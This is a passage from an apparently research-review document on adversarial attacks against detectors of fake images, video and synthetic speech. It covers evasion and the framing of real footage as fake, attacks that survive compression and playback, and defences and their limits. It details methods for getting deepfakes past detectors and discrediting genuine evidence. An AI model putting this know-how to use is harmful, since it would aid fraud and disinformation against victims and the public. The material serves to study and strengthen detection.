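The larger budget explains only part of the lead over AutoAttack's PGD, which had to stay within 8 gray levels. Without the mechanism that raises the budget, ARMOR++ still got 37.4% of the low-quality fakes past ViT-B/16. It also used more computation, evaluating the surrogates about 13,400 times per image compared with 5,000.

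It is less clear how much the language models contribute. Without the vision-language model's map of regions, the success rate fell from 44.3% to 21.8%. But the version with no agents reached only 1.2%, less than the 6.8% of a simple momentum attack, so its fixed settings were evidently poor. Korgialas and colleagues acknowledge that a well-tuned fixed combination might do better. The changes are also visible. The successful images had an average SSIM of 0.69 on ViT-B/16, lower than the average of any of the top three teams in the competition.

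### Are classical attacks better?

Mavali and colleagues argue that specialised attacks have distracted researchers from a more basic weakness, and that simpler, classical attacks are often more effective. They object that many specialised attacks depend on particular GANs or on detailed knowledge of how the image was made. This objection applies to the attacks through StyleGAN, but not to StatAttack, which works on finished images. They cite their own experiments to support the claim about effectiveness, but these compare five classical attacks with one another and include no specialised attacks.

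The studies that favour specialised attacks also have a gap. Hou and colleagues computed PGD on one surrogate at a time, which Mavali and colleagues also found fairly ineffective. Mavali and colleagues base their claim on Diverse Input, an attack with random resizing that Hou and colleagues did not test. StatAttack could therefore be better than ordinary PGD but no better than the best classical attack.

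Korgialas and colleagues tested Diverse Input with three surrogates, and it got at most 4.7% of the fakes past their detectors. It had defeated all four detectors in the earlier study by Mavali and colleagues. Both tests used a budget of 8 gray levels, so the budget can't explain the difference. Mavali and colleagues also found that raising the budget from 4 to 16 gray levels made most attacks only slightly more effective, while image quality dropped considerably.

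The choice of surrogates is a likelier explanation. Every target in Mavali and colleagues' tests had a surrogate with the same broad type of network, while Korgialas and colleagues used only convolutional surrogates against transformers. The studies also used different measures, and an AUROC that includes altered photographs can fall much further than the share of fakes that a detector flags.

Image quality may explain some of the disagreement, but that depends on how researchers measure it. In Mavali and colleagues' tests, Diverse Input had an average SSIM of 0.87. An AVA edit that opens a mouth could score much worse because it changes many pixels, even if the face looks normal to viewers. BRISQUE, by contrast, doesn't measure whether the content of the picture has changed. AADD-2025 used SSIM, which favours small pixel changes, but a latent-space attack still narrowly won.

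## Can video detectors be fooled, and can real footage be made to look fake?

The first attacks on video detectors treated a video as a series of separate images, as did most of the best face-swap detectors around 2020. A face tracker cut the face out of each frame, a convolutional network scored it, and the detector combined the scores. An attacker could alter the face in every frame, reassemble the video and expect it to pass as real.

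### Attacks on face-swap detectors

In *Adversarial Deepfakes*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020) altered 280 fake videos to fool detectors, changing each pixel value by at most 16 gray levels. A detector built on the network XceptionNet classified 99.9% of the altered frames as real when the video was uncompressed. Saving each frame as a JPEG reduced this to 58.5%. They then designed the attack to withstand random blurring, shifting, resizing and noise, which raised the rate after compression to 98.2%.

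Much of that gain came from larger changes to the frames. The prepared attack altered them by up to 3.3 gray levels on average, compared with 1.0 for the simple attack. When both altered frames by about 2 gray levels, 85.0% of frames from the prepared attack and 74.7% from the simple one passed after compression. The prepared attack also worked well in H.264, the usual format for online video, where about 80% of the frames passed even at a very high compression level.

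Hussain and colleagues also attacked a detector that reads seven consecutive frames together. The detector failed on every sequence, but the simple attack needed changes of about 9 gray levels instead of 1. It had been trained on different videos, so the extra resistance may not come from comparing frames.

An attacker without the detector's weights needed an average of 985 queries per frame for the simple attack, or about 300,000 for a ten-second video at 30 frames a second. *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues, 2020) instead tested whether attacks transfer between detectors, because a service can limit queries and hide its scores. The researchers used four detectors from the top three entries in the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a public competition. They altered 100 fake and 100 real videos and counted how many correct verdicts flipped.

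Changes computed on one detector flipped between 12% and 94% of another's verdicts. One obstacle was that the detectors used different face trackers, so each network received a slightly different crop. Designing the changes to withstand shifts, resizing and noise raised the range to 33.5–99%. A single pattern added to every frame of every video flipped 20–94.5% of the verdicts of detectors it was not computed on, but it could change each pixel by up to 40 gray levels, which made it fairly visible.

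Mamede and colleagues note that the four detectors differed in network, face tracker and preprocessing, so the experiment couldn't show which difference mattered. The detectors were also weak to begin with, scoring an AUROC of about 0.72 on the competition's test set.

### Why someone would frame real footage

Neekhara and colleagues altered real videos as well as fakes because someone might want to cover up a real event. People already try to do this without altering the video. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the "liar's dividend", in which someone denies real, damaging evidence by claiming that AI generated it. Cakiroglu and colleagues give an example from 2025, when the US president dismissed a White House video as AI-generated after his staff had confirmed it was genuine.

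Framing would give such a denial apparent technical support. The induced error would do more harm if people generally trusted the detector, because the denial would be more persuasive. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes a related trick that works even when the detector makes no error. Someone uses a generator to make a synthetic image similar to a real one, then uses the detector's correct result on the synthetic image to cast doubt on the real one.

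Framing real footage as fake changes only the attacker's copy of a video, so anyone who has the original can still test it. The attack is therefore most dangerous when the altered copy appears first or spreads further than the original.

### What CivicBench contains

Cakiroglu and colleagues built CivicBench to test both kinds of attack on political video. Eight open generators each made one clip from each of the same 1,350 prompts, for a total of 10,800 fakes. The prompts describe nine kinds of scene, such as speeches, press briefings and protests. Any politicians, parties and countries they name are invented, so the researchers can share the clips freely, unlike collections of deepfakes of real politicians. One generator produced look-alikes of four heads of state whom no prompt had named, and the researchers removed those clips after comparing faces with portraits of 12,900 politicians.

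The 2,632 real clips come from sources such as the White House, the US State Department, the US Senate, the Kremlin and recordings of demonstrations. Each detector receives 11 frames per clip.

Real and generated clips can differ in ways unrelated to how they were made. In the benchmark used by Cakiroglu and colleagues, frame rate alone separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.895. They also tested two detectors that use changes between frames, ReStraV and D3. When they kept only real clips with the same sampling rate as most of the fakes, ReStraV's AUROC rose from 0.448 to 0.679 and D3's from 0.475 to 0.707. The detectors' below-chance results on the full benchmark therefore partly reflect frame rate.

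### Published detectors under attack

The table shows six published detectors trained on a general video benchmark. Each detector's threshold is set so that it flags 5% of CivicBench's real clips as fake. The attacker knows the full detector and may change each pixel value by 1 gray level.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC, no attack | Fakes flagged, no attack | Fakes flagged under evasion | Real clips flagged under framing |
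|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP probe | Single frames | 0.781 | 36.4% | 0% | 100% |
| STREAM | The compressed video stream | 0.714 | 30.9% | 0% | 100% |
| STREAM-MV | Motion vectors | 0.602 | 11.1% | 1.8% | 76.8% |
| MV-MobileNet | Motion vectors | 0.587 | 8.6% | 4.5% | 34.8% |
| D3 | Changes between frames | 0.475 | 2.8% | 0% | 100% |
| ReStraV | Changes between frames | 0.448 | 0.9% | 0% | 98.6% |

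After the attack, no detector flagged more than 4.5% of the fakes, but most had flagged few before it, and ReStraV had flagged less than 1%. The same detectors' results on ordinary generated video are better evidence of the attack's effect. On the general benchmark AIGVDBench, STREAM flagged 93.0% of fakes and the CLIP probe 77.6%, and neither flagged any after an attack of 2 gray levels.

The framing results don't have this problem, because every detector starts with few false alarms. Four of the six detectors flagged all or nearly all of the attacked real clips. Because the test used only 69 real clips per detector, MV-MobileNet's rate could be between about 23% and 46%, but sampling error can't explain the other failures. The pattern held on 71 official statements from another dataset, DF26. At 1 gray level, the same four detectors flagged every statement, STREAM-MV flagged 97%, and MV-MobileNet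 flagged 76%.

Testing only evasion would have missed much of this vulnerability. Evasion lowers MV-MobileNet's true-positive rate by only about four percentage points, but framing makes it flag roughly a third of real clips as fake.

### Margin and reach

Cakiroglu and colleagues explain these failures by comparing two distances. A clip's margin is how far its score lies on the correct side of the threshold. An attack's reach is how far it can move that score towards the threshold. For a fake clip *x* with score *s*(*x*) and threshold τ, they are

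$$\rho(x) = s(x) - \tau, \qquad r(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{x'} \big(s(x) - s(x')\big)$$

where *x*′ ranges over every clip that differs from *x* by at most ε gray levels in each pixel value. The lowest score the attacker can produce is *s*(*x*) − *r*(*x*, ε). The detector still flags the clip if this score is at least τ, which is the same as

$$\rho(x) \ge r(x,\varepsilon)$$

For a real clip, the margin is τ − *s*(*x*) and the reach is the largest possible increase in the score. The margin must be strictly greater than the reach because a detector also flags a score equal to the threshold.

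So far this only restates what it means to cross a threshold. It becomes useful because reach grows in a predictable way. On the detectors built to resist attacks, raising the budget from 1 to 4 gray levels increased the median reach by a factor of 3.8 to 4.4, close to the factor of 4 that exact proportionality would give. If *r*(*x*, ε) ≈ ε · *r*(*x*, 1), a clip keeps its label up to a budget of about

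$$\varepsilon_{\text{break}} \approx \frac{\rho(x)}{r(x,1)}$$

Suppose a detector labels a clip fake if it scores above 2.0, and a fake clip scores 5.0. An attack that changes pixels by up to 1 gray level lowers the score by 0.6, to 4.4. If the score keeps falling at that rate, an attack of about 5 gray levels should bring it down to the threshold (3.0 ÷ 0.6 = 5). The score would be about 2.6 at 4 gray levels, still above the threshold, and about 1.4 at 6.

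A real clip that scores 0.5 on the same detector and has the same reach has a margin of 1.5, so framing should succeed at about 2.5 gray levels. Raising the threshold to 2.5 would protect this clip up to about 3.3 gray levels, but the fake would evade detection at 4.2 instead of 5. Moving the threshold therefore reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while reducing the reach protects both clips.

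The approximation worked well on CivicBench. Cakiroglu and colleagues used each clip's margin and its reach at 1 gray level to predict the share of clips that would break at 4 gray levels, and their predictions were within 11 percentage points for both evasion and framing. Such predictions tend to underestimate the share that breaks, because PGD may not find the most damaging change and the true reach may be larger.

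The median pixel change needed to fool STREAM was 0.08 gray levels for evasion (making fake video pass as real) and 0.26 for framing (making real video look fake). Both figures are extrapolations, since pixels in an ordinary video file can't change by less than one level. Even the smallest possible attack is therefore typically several times stronger than it needs to be.

Detectors differ much more in reach than in margin. On AIGVDBench, the CLIP probe had a median margin of 0.019 and a median reach of 0.296 at 1 gray level, measured on a common scale. A similar probe on a robust encoder had almost the same margin, 0.022, but a reach of only 0.0022. The ordinary CLIP probe fails because tiny changes to the pixels move its features so far, not because its scores are unusually close to the decision threshold.

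### Why motion vectors only look robust

An attacker can change the motion vectors that some detectors read, even though the codec's search for the best-matching block gives PGD no useful gradient. This works on a vector if another block matches almost as well as the one the codec chose.

In this analysis, the codec matches the current block to the candidate block in the previous frame with the lowest mean absolute difference. Let *g* be the gap between the lowest difference and the second-lowest. If an attacker changes both frames by at most ε, each difference changes by at most 2ε and the gap by at most 4ε. The attacker therefore cannot change the motion vector if *g* is greater than 4ε.

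An attacker who changes only the current frame can flip the vector when

$$g < 2\varepsilon q$$

Here *q* is the share of the block's pixels whose values lie between the two candidates' values and at least ε from the second candidate's. Moving such a pixel towards the second candidate lowers that candidate's cost and raises the first's by the same amount.

Suppose the best match for a block of 16 by 16 pixels has an error of 3.00 and the next best has an error of 3.15. This gap of 0.15 is the median for generated clips in CivicBench. Changing one suitable pixel by 1 gray level narrows the gap by 2/256, or about 0.008, so changing 20 of the 256 pixels this way is enough to make the codec choose the other block. For real clips, the median gap is 0.34, so it takes 44 pixels.

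Only 4.8% of blocks in the generated clips and 10.9% in the real ones had a gap large enough to guarantee that the vector stays the same when pixels change by at most 1 gray level. A flip can also shift the vector by more than one pixel. On two general benchmarks, the gap to the best candidate at least two pixels away was below 2 gray levels in 60% to 74% of blocks, which is small enough for a flip if enough of the block's pixels are suitable.

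Unstable vectors help an attacker only if the attacker can find flips that move the detector's score the right way. When Cakiroglu and colleagues included searches through the codec, the share of fakes that MV-MobileNet flagged on AIGVDBench fell from 56.9% to 5.7% at 2 gray levels. On another benchmark, GenVidBench, it fell only from 95.6% to 72.0%. Each search was limited to 1,000 queries, so an attacker who made more might do better on GenVidBench.

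### Optical flow and transfer between architectures

Optical flow describes motion more finely, by estimating where each pixel moves between frames. Musso compares detectors that use it with several other types in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Fake-Video Detectors Under Adversarial Perturbations*. Features based on flow were more stable than those based on colour, but only if the flow came from unaltered frames. In practice the detector has to compute flow from the video the attacker uploads, so changing the colours also corrupts the motion information.

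Earlier work on recognising actions in video found the same effect. In *Motion-Excited Sampler* (2020), an attack aimed at a model that uses colour frames also cut the accuracy of a model that uses only optical flow, from 40.6% to 12.4%, when the flow came from the altered videos. Adding a motion branch to a detector therefore doesn't give it an independent check.

Musso also finds that attacks transfer best between detectors of the same architectural family, as they usually do for images. Attacks computed on transformers worked better against convolutional networks than the reverse, so an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture might do better using a transformer as the surrogate.

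In the same benchmark, convolutional detectors that process single frames failed under every attack, those that also convolve across time resisted slightly, and transformers resisted all but the most aggressive attacks. The abstract gives no figures for this ranking, and a result in CivicBench is a reason not to rely on it. The CLIP probe tested there is also a transformer, and it has the kind of frozen encoder that Musso credits with added stability. An attack of 1 gray level still defeated it completely, so architecture alone evidently doesn't make a detector robust.

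### What survives an upload

Framing survives an upload less often than evasion does. When Cakiroglu and colleagues re-encoded the successful attacks on STREAM at H.264's default quality, 53% of the framings and 74% of the evasions still worked. After a stronger simulated conversion, which shrinks the video to 360 pixels high and compresses it more heavily, 20% of the framings and 45% of the evasions still worked.

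Compression probably weakens attempts to frame real footage as fake more than attempts to hide fakes, because compression itself tends to make a clip look real to STREAM. Default re-encoding alone hid 19% of the unattacked fakes but caused false alarms on only 1% of the unattacked real clips.

An attacker who expects the conversion can include it in the search. When Cakiroglu and colleagues scored every candidate change after the stronger conversion, their attack at 4 gray levels made STREAM label 38% of real clips as fake. The same attack did not make their own detector, Tau-Anchor, mislabel any additional real clips.

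Sharing a fake video on social media may help it evade detectors, even without deliberate alteration. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, simulated the processing videos undergo when shared on social media. Across five configurations of language models fine-tuned to detect generated video, the average share of fakes flagged fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. Someone trying to make real footage look fake therefore has a better chance if a journalist or fact-checker tests the altered file directly, rather than a copy shared on social media.

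## How are detectors of synthetic speech attacked and defended?

Some services use speaker verification, which compares a caller's voice with an earlier recording to check their identity. A cloned voice can pass this check, so operators often add a detector of synthetic speech. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on both systems. An attacker may have to defeat both with the same recording.

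### Waveforms, spectrograms and the equal error rate

A digital recording is a list of samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, four seconds of sound make 64,000 numbers, usually scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Waveform detectors take this list as input. Many recent ones pass it through wav2vec 2.0, a foundation model for speech, and feed its output to a classifier.

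Spectrogram detectors first turn the recording into a picture of frequency against time by cutting the sound into short, overlapping windows and measuring each window's energy at each frequency. Gradients pass through this conversion, so an attacker can compute how each audio sample affects the verdict. Some early attacks altered the spectrogram itself, but they lost much of their effect when the attacker turned it back into sound, as Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023) note in *Malafide*.

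Researchers usually score speech detectors by the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. Guessing gives an EER of 50%, and an EER above 50% means the detector tends to rank real speech as more suspicious than fake speech.

The EER can understate the harm an attack does, because researchers calculate it at a new threshold chosen after the attack, while a deployed detector keeps its old one. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) used PGD to attack AASIST, a widely used waveform detector. At the original threshold, 94% of the fakes it had caught before the attack passed as real, while the EER rose from 1.2% to 61.9%.

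### What counts as a small change in sound

Kayhan and Yan let PGD change each sample by at most 0.005, which is 46 decibels below the loudest sound the file can hold. Whether anyone hears such a change depends on what else is audible at that moment. The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\text{root-mean-square level of the speech}}{\text{root-mean-square level of the change}}$$

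If the change uses the whole budget at every sample, speech at a level of 0.05 is 20 decibels louder than the change and partly masks it. In a pause with a background level of 0.001, the change is 14 decibels louder than the background, and a listener may hear a hiss.

An attacker may not need to hide the changes made to a fake recording. *DeePen* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) points out that noise or muffled sound can even make a fake more believable, for example if the attacker claims that a hidden microphone recorded it. The attacker does have to preserve the words and the voice. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) therefore tests each altered recording with a speech recogniser and a speaker-recognition model, and discards it if more than about 15% of the words change or the voice similarity falls below 0.80.

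### Passing two checks with one recording

A speaker-verification system turns each recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, called an embedding, and accepts the caller if the two embeddings are similar enough. Let *v*(*x*′) be this similarity for an altered recording *x*′, and let *d*(*x*′) be the detector's score, where a higher value here means "more likely real". The attacker has to reach both thresholds, τ<sub>v</sub> and τ<sub>d</sub>. One joint loss that expresses this aim is

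$$L(x') = \max\big(0,\ \tau_v - v(x')\big) + \lambda \max\big(0,\ \tau_d - d(x')\big)$$

Each term measures how far the recording falls short of one threshold, and λ sets the weight of the detector term relative to the voice-match term. The loss is zero only when the recording passes both checks. The two terms can conflict, because a change that removes the traces of synthesis may also distort the voice.

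Panariello and colleagues describe an earlier attack that targeted both the speaker verification system and the detector. It needed a separate change for each speaker and had no explicit safeguard for speech quality. Their own attack, Malafide, targets only the detector, on the assumption that the cloned voice can already pass verification. It is designed to fool the detector while leaving the voice mostly unchanged.

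### Malafide and its successors

Malafide is a filter that the attacker computes once for each speech generator and then applies to anything that generator produces. It replaces each sample with a weighted sum of the samples around it. If *s*<sub>i</sub> are fake recordings from one generator and *m* is the list of weights, the attack solves

$$\max_{m} \sum_i d(s_i * m)$$

where the star stands for convolution, the operation that applies the filter. A filter with 257 weights spans 16 milliseconds and works on recordings of any length, even while someone is speaking. To protect the voice, Panariello and colleagues reset the central weight to 1 after every update, so that the original sound stays dominant.

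They computed the filters on half of the test recordings in ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and synthetic speech, and tested them on the other half. The table gives the highest equal error rate (EER) across seven filter lengths. One filter mainly weakened the sound near 450, 900, 1,300, 4,000 and 8,000 hertz, which suggests that the detector RawNet2 finds that generator's traces near those frequencies.

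| Detector tested | No filter | Filters computed on AASIST | Filters computed on RawNet2 | Filters computed on the wav2vec 2.0 detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.7% | 13.9% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| RawNet2 | 3.3% | 23.9% | 22.0% | 12.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 detector | 1.0% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 12.3% |

The attack transferred unevenly between detectors. RawNet2 did badly whichever detector the attacker used to compute the filters, but filters computed on the wav2vec 2.0 detector made fakes easier for AASIST to catch.

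Panariello and colleagues then combined each detector with speaker verification and attacked the combined system with 257-weight filters computed on that detector. The EER rose from 1.2% to 11.2% with AASIST and from 2.6% to 7.0% with RawNet2, but only from 1.5% to 1.6% with the wav2vec 2.0 detector. They suggest that fooling this detector takes so much distortion that the voice no longer matches the claimed speaker's. These rates also count real people claiming to be someone else, so they depend on how many of the test attempts are fakes.

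*Malacopula* (Todisco, Panariello and colleagues, 2024) took the opposite approach and optimised only the voice match. Its filter also uses powers of the signal, which lets it add frequencies that the original recording lacks. With the filter, cloned voices fooled three verification systems more often, including one that was not used to compute or select the filters. But estimated speech quality dropped from around 3 or 4 to between 1 and 2 on a five-point scale, and AASIST became better at catching the fakes from all but two of the thirteen generators.

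The two aims don't always conflict this strongly. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) attacks speaker verification with generated speech. It reports that changing the vocoder, which produces the final waveform, can greatly affect whether a detector recognises the speech as fake. *2D-Malafide* (2024) applies the filter idea to detectors of fake faces.

The field's main public competition included attacks of this kind for the first time in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024). The attacks in the new dataset badly weakened the organisers' baseline detectors, but the competitors' detectors did much better. The evaluation set contains sixteen kinds of attack and recordings processed with various codecs, according to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025).

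### Pitch shifts, filters and background music

An attacker can also alter recordings with ordinary audio software, without using gradients. In *DeePen*, Müller and colleagues applied 17 such changes, with random settings, to real and fake recordings and ran the results through six open detectors and three commercial ones. The table shows the share of ASVspoof 2019 recordings that the commercial systems classified correctly.

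| Change | Real speech: systems I, II, III | Fake speech: systems I, II, III |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 100%, 95% | 99%, 96%, 98% |
| Pitch shift, up to 5 semitones | 16%, 32%, 10% | 85%, 98%, 99% |
| Change of speed | 14%, 25%, 3% | 84%, 100%, 100% |
| Removing low frequencies | 100%, 100%, 99% | 69%, 57%, 68% |
| Background music | 98%, 98%, 77% | 79%, 80%, 78% |

Making detectors flag real speech as fake was much easier than getting fake speech past them. Whether the pitch and speed results count as errors depends partly on how "fake" is defined, because a real recording with a shifted pitch has been manipulated, and an operator might want to know that. But flagging it is still a false alarm for someone who has to decide whether a person really spoke the words.

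The same change can affect detectors differently. Adding music mostly helped fake speech get past the commercial detectors, but it made the open ones flag real speech as fake. With music added, the open detectors classified only 22% to 64% of real speech correctly.

The *DeePen* changes were random. Resemble AI, which sells a detector, built Proteus to search for the most harmful combinations of changes and tested it on the company's own detector. The search tried 17,405 chains of two or three changes, of which 4,847 kept the words and the voice intact. The 100 largest shifts in the detector's score were all on real speech. Adding artificial reverberation and then compressing the file with the Opus codec raised one real recording's "fake" score by 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.

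The order of the changes also matters. In one chain, automatic volume control raised the score by 0.13, and the MP3 compression that followed added another 0.51. The search used four real and four fake recordings, so it shows that such failures exist but is little evidence of how common they are. Its results match *DeePen*'s finding that framing is the easier direction.

Newer open detectors withstand some of these changes well. Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested four of them on equal numbers of real and fake recordings, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 99% with added noise and at 97% or 98% after MP3 compression. It fell to between 67% and 74% after pitch shifting, and to between 55% and 61% after compression with EnCodec. EnCodec rebuilds sound with a neural network, so it may leave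 traces in real speech like those of a speech generator, much as an image autoencoder does in photographs.

Some attacks search for synthetic speech that a detector already misses, rather than altering a finished recording. *FoeGlass* (2026) describes one such method. Compared with sampling speech without guidance, it improved the attack success rate by up to 27% on AASIST and up to 42% on RawNetLite, another waveform detector.

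### A benchmark of twelve detectors

In *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, Uddin, Farooq and colleagues (2025) compared six waveform detectors with six spectrogram detectors. They trained all twelve on three datasets and tested them on those and two others. Four of their eight attacks were plain processing. The other four used gradients, and two of these, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, look for the smallest change that fools the detector. The table gives the average EER over the detectors and datasets. Some of the paper's averages differ by a few points from those calculated from its individual results.

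| Attack | Waveform detectors | Spectrogram detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 19% |
| Pitch shift | 43% | 44% |
| Median filtering | 42% | 49% |
| Added noise | 47% | 49% |
| Coarser rounding of samples | 42% | 53% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 62% | 61% |
| PGD | 87% | 62% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 47% | 60% |
| DeepFool | 47% | 57% |

Spectrogram detectors performed better before the attacks, and PGD seems to have harmed them less. However, their results under attack are unreliable because, on one dataset, each spectrogram detector has exactly the same result under all four gradient attacks. This is very unlikely for attacks that differ so much.

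Other results are impossible as printed. In one case, the paper reports an EER of 23% and an AUROC of 0.54. An EER of 23% means that 77% of fakes score above the threshold and 77% of real recordings score below it. The fake must then outscore the real recording in at least 0.77 × 0.77, or 59%, of pairs, so the AUROC must be at least 0.59. The benchmark therefore can't be used to tell which kind of detector is more robust.

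The waveform results are more useful, but they mix attacks of very different strength. The budget for the fast gradient sign method ranged from 0.001 to 0.2, a fifth of the loudest possible level, and the largest pitch shift was an octave. Uddin and colleagues measured sound quality only near the weak end of these ranges, so their finding that the attacks hardly distort the recording doesn't apply to the stronger settings.

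### Attacks played through a loudspeaker

An attacker who can upload a file or feed sound straight into a call controls every audio sample. If the system records through its own microphone, the attack must still work after being played through a loudspeaker and mixed with room echoes and background noise. Kamel and colleagues conclude that small calculated changes to the audio often fail under these conditions.

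Attacks on speaker verification don't always fail when they are played aloud and re-recorded. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, played attacks through three devices and recorded them on three others. They also trained a neural network to imitate playback and recording, and computed the attacks through it, just as attackers prepare image attacks for resizing or compression. This raised the success rate by an average of 17.8 percentage points, and at least 33.5% of the attacks still worked after playback.

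These results concern speaker verification, and a detector of synthetic speech may respond differently. Malafide's filters seem more likely than sample-by-sample noise to survive playback in a room, because the room itself acts roughly like a filter and the frequencies that the attack weakened would stay weak. However, Panariello and colleagues tested the filters only on digital files. Playback can also leave its own traces, which might reveal that the speech is a recording.

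### What retraining recovers

Uddin and colleagues retrained their four best detectors on attacked recordings. Two of these were waveform detectors, whose average EER had been 24% without an attack and about 38% over the eight attacks. Adversarial training lowered the EER under attack to 28%, recovering roughly two thirds of the loss. They don't say whether they recomputed the gradient attacks on the retrained detectors. If they didn't, the 28% figure shows resistance to the old attacks but not to an attacker who knows about the defence.

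Retraining also works against simple audio processing. In *DeePen*, it raised a wav2vec 2.0 detector's average accuracy on altered recordings from 82.0% to 94.9%, while accuracy on unaltered ones fell only from 99.4% to 99.1%. Training on nine of the 17 types of alteration worked almost as well as training on all of them. For example, a detector trained on speed changes was also more accurate on pitch-shifted recordings. But accuracy on these was still only about 80% after retraining, and the test included no new alterations chosen to defeat the retrained detector.

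Resemble AI comes closer to such a test because it reruns Proteus after each round of retraining to look for new weaknesses, but it has not published error rates from those later rounds.

Li and colleagues used a language model to choose which detectors to run on each recording, without changing the detectors themselves. During training, a second program repeatedly chose the kinds of processing that most often caused errors. Average accuracy on altered recordings was 91%, against 89% for the best single detector. The second program had access to the defence's performance, but it could only choose from a fixed list of ordinary changes and never used gradients.

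### SHIELD

In *SHIELD*, Uddin, Khan and colleagues (2025) addressed attacks in which a generative network alters a fake recording. They trained the network to fool several surrogate detectors at once while keeping the sound close to the original and making it resemble real speech. Three such networks cut the average accuracy of seven detectors from 95.5% to 59.8% on ASVspoof 2019, and from 99.4% to 38.5% on recordings collected from the internet. The effect varied widely. On ASVspoof 2019, one network reduced the accuracy of the detector RawNet3 from 99.9% to 0.3%, while another left it at 99.2%.

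SHIELD passes each recording through its own generative network and gives a classifier both the original and the output. This step adds a generator's traces to real speech, but an attacked recording already has similar traces, so its two versions should be more alike. SHIELD distinguished real from attacked speech with an average accuracy of 98% to 99.6%, even when the attacker's network differed from its own.

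The published tests of SHIELD don't include unattacked fakes. Its classifier learned to distinguish real speech from attacked speech, so an operator can't tell from these results whether it would catch an ordinary fake. Uddin and colleagues also didn't test SHIELD against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could add SHIELD to the surrogates that the generative network learns to fool.

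### Purification switched on by a detector of attacks

Diffusion models can purify a recording by adding noise to it and then removing the noise. Strong purification can erase the traces of synthesis along with the attack, which makes an ordinary fake look real. Kayhan and Yan avoid this by purifying strongly only when they suspect an attack.

1. The system purifies the recording *x* lightly, which gives a copy *x̂*.
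2. It computes how much the detector's "real" score drops, *d*(*x*) − *d*(*x̂*). An attacked fake owes its high score to a fragile change, so its score should drop sharply, while the score of an unattacked recording should barely move.
3. If the drop is unusually large compared with that of unattacked recordings, the system purifies the original strongly and gives the result to the detector. Otherwise the detector judges the original.

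Their tests, unlike those of SHIELD, included an attacker who knew about the defence. This attacker targeted the whole procedure, using BPDA to deal with hidden gradients and expectation over transformation to deal with randomness. The table gives the EER of AASIST under both attacks, each with a budget of 0.005.

| Defence | No attack | PGD, attacker unaware of the defence | PGD, attacker aware of the defence |
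|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 61.9% | 64.2% |
| Coarser rounding of samples | 4.1% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Purifying every recording equally | 4.1% | 9.2% | 26.7% |
| Purifying suspected attacks strongly | 1.8% | 4.3% | 25.0% |

The adaptive attack succeeded mainly because the system flagged only 33% of attacked fakes when the attacker took it into account, compared with 93% when the attacker was unaware of it. Simple rounding did better than the diffusion model in the adaptive test, but the test used only 120 fakes and 120 real recordings, and the difference was about ten of each. On another detector, RawGAT-ST, the new method had the lowest EER of any defence, 13.3% compared with 23.3% for no defence.

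Even these figures may be too favourable. The adaptive attack took 20 steps, whereas the ordinary attack on RawGAT-ST needed 100, and Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that a longer attack might do more damage. They also computed all of their attacks on the detector under test. Wang, Lei and colleagues warn that alarms based on a change in score can fail when the attacker used a different model, because the score may shift by a different amount.

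The defence is also slow. On one graphics processor, it took an average of 8 to 15 seconds to process an unattacked recording and 31 to 52 seconds to process an attacked one. That may be acceptable for checking an uploaded file, but it is too slow for a live phone call.

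## What makes image and video detectors harder to fool?

Many image and video detectors use features from a pretrained encoder, which largely determines how much a small change to the pixels can shift the detector's score. The defence with the clearest results replaces this encoder with one that already resists attacks. Training the detector on attacked examples can add protection, but the benefit doesn't always extend to unfamiliar data.

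### Robust encoders

Mavali and colleagues started with a detector made of CLIP's image encoder and one linear layer. They replaced the encoder with the one from RobustCLIP, a version of CLIP whose developers had trained it further on attacked images. That training needs no labels and teaches the encoder to produce nearly the same features for an image before and after an attack. Mavali and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained only the linear layer, on the same images as before, so the defence adds little work to building a detector.

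They tried two versions of the encoder, one trained against changes of up to 2 gray levels and the other against changes of up to 4. The table gives the AUROC under attacks of 8 gray levels on both fakes and photographs.

| Attack | Ordinary CLIP | RobustCLIP, 2 gray levels | RobustCLIP, 4 gray levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 0.883 | 0.844 |
| PGD | 0.001 | 0.723 | 0.765 |
| PGD on several surrogates | 0.000 | 0.758 | 0.781 |
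| Diverse Input | 0.001 | 0.605 | 0.722 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.286 | 0.773 | 0.781 |
| Queries to the target | 0.662 | 0.765 | 0.782 |

The paper's text gives higher figures for the Diverse Input attack, 0.689 and 0.757, than the results table used here. Even by the higher figures, the detector performs much worse than it did before the attack. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the version trained at 4 gray levels flagged 54.4% of unattacked fakes but only 29.7% under Diverse Input. Ordinary CLIP flagged 65.9% of unattacked fakes and none under Diverse Input.

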